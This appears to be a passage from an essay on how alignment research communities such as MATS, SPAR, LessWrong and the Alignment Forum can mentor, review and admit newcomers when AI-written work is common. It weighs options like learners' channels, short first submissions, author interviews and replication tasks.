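According to an older SPAR page, mentors typically spend two to ten hours a week on a project. With two or three newcomers per project, each newcomer takes roughly 10 to 50 hours of a mentor's time over a 13-week round. In that time, the mentor could have reviewed 5 to 25 papers at two hours each.

This comparison overstates the burden of mentoring, because mentors get help with their own research. The supply of mentors can also grow. SPAR typically accepts mentors with at least as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS scholar, so people can go from learning to supervising fairly quickly. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to be MATS mentors, twice as many as took part, so the number of mentors may be limited more by funding or applicants' suitability than by willingness. MATS also employs research managers, who hold regular check-ins and help with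 stalled projects.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how AI tools change the hours a mentor needs to spend. The tools can explain a paper or fix a bug at any time, which should save mentors many small questions, but they also let a newcomer bring far more results to each meeting. MATS announced a computing allowance of $12,000 a fellow for summer 2026 and doubled it to $24,000 for winter 2027. When AI agents ran whole research projects, as described earlier, the experts complained mainly about the reasoning. Mentors will probably spend less time on engineering and more on what to study and what the results mean, but their total hours could rise or fall.

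Hackathons need less expert time because teams build a small project over a few days and experts mainly judge the results. A weekend is enough to find out whether someone enjoys the work, but too short for much feedback and revision. AI agents can also now build an impressive demonstration by themselves.

### Feedback that nobody learns from

People without a mentor can still post on a forum. In early 2026, a LessWrong user pointed out that the site is partly a training ground. It had accepted weaker work from students because comments motivated them and helped them improve. The user warned that AI-written posts might soon be as good as a student's, but would not get better with feedback and would crowd out the students who needed it.

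A rough calculation shows how much the value of reviewing beginners' posts depends on how many authors learn from the feedback. Suppose an expert spends two hours on each post, and one post in 20 is useful as it stands and saves other researchers ten hours. The average post then saves half an hour. If the feedback also helps one author in five go on to do work that saves 20 hours, that adds four hours per post, for a total of four and a half. If the posts are just as good but only one author in 50 improves that much, the total falls to 54 minutes, which is less time than the expert spent.

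Another user asked why a forum should want a post by a junior MATS fellow who used a lot of AI but reject a similar post by an outsider. One reason is that the fellow has a mentor, who can ask how the experiment worked and will notice if the fellow can't explain it. The outsider may have learned just as much, but a moderator can't easily tell. AI use alone doesn't show that a newcomer has little to contribute, since some of curl's AI-assisted newcomers have become regular contributors.

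One user suggested tracking how long authors spend editing a post on the site. This would favour slow writers, and an AI agent could easily fake the editing time. The remedies below are meant to show more directly whether an author is learning, or to reduce the effort spent reading work by authors who are not.

### A separate channel for learners

The user who described LessWrong as a training ground suggested a stricter standard for posts that get visibility on the site, and a separate channel where students could post weaker work. Wikipedia has tried something similar with its Articles for Creation process, in which newcomers write a draft away from the main encyclopedia and an experienced editor decides whether to publish it.

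Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker (2014), in *Accept, decline, postpone*, found that newcomers to English Wikipedia produced fewer lasting articles after reviewing drafts before publication became popular in 2011. About two-thirds of reviews took less than a day, so slow reviewing was not the main problem. But newcomers never submitted 29% of their drafts for review. Other editors also contributed less to drafts than to published articles, partly because drafts were harder to find through search engines and links. Reviewers felt that declining an article was safest, because other editors criticised them for approving weak ones.

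The study compares periods and types of article, so other changes may explain some of the difference. Still, a hidden learners' channel on an alignment forum would probably have the same problems. It would work better if anyone could read and search it, and if a few named people had time set aside to answer posts. They should also get credit for the good work they find, so that rejecting everything isn't the safest choice.

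### Short first submissions

A forum could ask a newcomer to start with one page giving the claim, the main evidence and a result that would prove the claim wrong. If 100 people submit full papers and each takes half an hour to read, a moderator needs 50 hours. If the moderator instead spends three minutes on each of 100 one-page summaries and then reads 20 full papers, the work takes 15 hours.

A summary page saves moderators reading time, but it doesn't show what the author understands, because AI can write the page too. Moderators could also miss a good idea that the author summarised badly.

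Starting with small tasks may also help newcomers learn. Warncke-Wang and colleagues cite a study of Wikipedia's education programme, in which students begin with simple corrections and move on to harder tasks. The students made better contributions than similar newcomers and were more likely to stay. But they also had the support of a structured programme, so the small tasks may not explain all of the difference.

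### Questioning the author

A reviewer could also talk to the author for 15 minutes. The invented flattery paper in the previous section claimed that switching off one part of a model stopped it flattering users. A reviewer might ask what would happen if the user were right, and why. An author who understood the experiment could at least suggest an answer and a way to test it. Wouter van Doorn passed this kind of test in writing when he defended his Erdős proof to Terence Tao.

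Questioning authors about their work is a poor test for theorems, because others can check a proof without the author's help. Liam Price would probably have failed such a test, since he could not verify the proof of problem 1196 that he got from a chatbot. Mathematicians could, and the proof was right. Questioning suits conceptual arguments better, because readers often have to rely on the author's judgment.

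Interviews also disadvantage people who are nervous or speaking a second language, and an author can have an AI suggest answers during the call. LessWrong made about 11 rejections a day in mid-2025. Interviewing every rejected author for 15 minutes would have taken nearly three hours a day, so a forum could use interviews only for work that had already passed a first reading.

### Replication as a first task

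Newcomers could begin by replicating someone else's experiment. This would give them a clear question and a result to compare theirs with, and it would help the field estimate its replication rate, which is still unknown.

Organisers could list findings with public code and let newcomers claim them one at a time to check, as the Equational Theories Project did with its tasks. The list could also include a few experiments with flaws the organisers already know about, so that newcomers could show their skill without credentials, as on Space Warps.

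An AI agent can do a simple rerun of a published experiment in about an hour, so matching the published numbers would show little about the newcomer. It would be better for the newcomer to choose a control the original researchers left out and predict the result in writing before running it. The newcomer might get the idea from an AI, but an organiser can read a prediction and a single new result in a few minutes.

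When a replication fails, somebody still has to investigate, because the mistake could be the newcomer's or the original author's. Having a second newcomer repeat the replication would help, provided the two do not rely on the same AI agent. It may also be hard to build a career on replications if employers and journals prefer new findings. Organisers could make up for this by counting replications towards a place in a programme or a role as a reviewer.

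### From contributor to reviewer

Newcomers who do several good replications could start reviewing experiments of the same kind. Mathlib already promotes reviewers this way, which helps its reviewing capacity grow with the number of contributors. An alignment venue could have experts repeat a small sample of each new reviewer's work before relying on it.

Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only members can post there directly. Other people post on LessWrong, and members have long been able to promote that work to the Alignment Forum. In a discussion titled *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, someone who approved members said people usually got in by writing comments that members promoted, doing alignment work that the approver recognised and thought good, or attending certain events. The last two routes favour people who already have contacts in the field.

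### Who gets left out

In 2021, a researcher who had co-written a long review of interpretability research complained publicly about this system in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The researcher described a long and opaque process that ended in refusal. Three applications had gone unanswered, and the researcher could reach the moderators only through a friend. The researcher could not even reply to comments on the review, because a software bug let only the first author do so.

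In the discussion of *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a moderator apologised for a bug and poor communication but defended the high bar for membership. The moderator compared members to curators, and later to journal editors, because they choose what the forum publishes. When the team set up the forum, nearly all the researchers it consulted said they would not take part in an open forum. Non-members could still post on LessWrong and get replies immediately.

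The researcher had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference, and thought other academics would not want to post on a rationality site first. They suggested trial memberships or a separate channel for new authors. The moderator answered that trials would take too much work and that people would be angry when they lost access. Submission queues would also leave authors waiting days for a response.

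The moderators judged that the researcher's record fell short without more relevant papers or strong references. But one of them admitted that they had not followed interpretability closely and that the decision might come to look silly. Interpretability has since become a major part of alignment research. Capable outsiders are especially likely to work on something the gatekeepers don't know well, so a high bar can lead gatekeepers to reject good researchers even when they apply it carefully.

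Other outsiders have had similar trouble getting an answer. In *Issue with AI alignment*, one describes writing to a moderator, then emailing the team, and finally posting in a public thread, after each earlier message got no reply. These are individual complaints, and moderators also receive many messages from people whose work is poor.

Training programmes can leave people out too. MATS checks references, which favours applicants who already know someone respected, and few people can easily spend three months abroad. But the programme pays a stipend and covers housing and travel, and MATS (2026) says it looks for talent that traditional routes overlook, including technical researchers with no machine-learning experience. SPAR's part-time projects suit people who cannot leave a job.

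In 2021, the Alignment Forum's moderator offered a partial remedy. If a LessWrong post had not been promoted after a day, its author could ask whether it would be and get a clear answer within 24 hours. The moderator was getting one or two such requests a month and could handle ten times as many, but did not offer to give reasons for a refusal.

The moderator thought that giving feedback on every submission would take two or three full-time people, and that rejecting posts without a reason would make authors angrier. The researcher replied that people are angriest when they have no recourse. The Stack Overflow study supports giving at least a short explanation, and LessWrong's rejection log now usually includes one. Halfaker and colleagues cite evidence that newcomers are more likely to keep contributing after personal messages than after standard ones. A moderator could choose a standard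 reason and add a sentence about the post. At LessWrong's mid-2025 rate of about 11 rejections a day, spending two minutes on each would have taken about 22 minutes a day.
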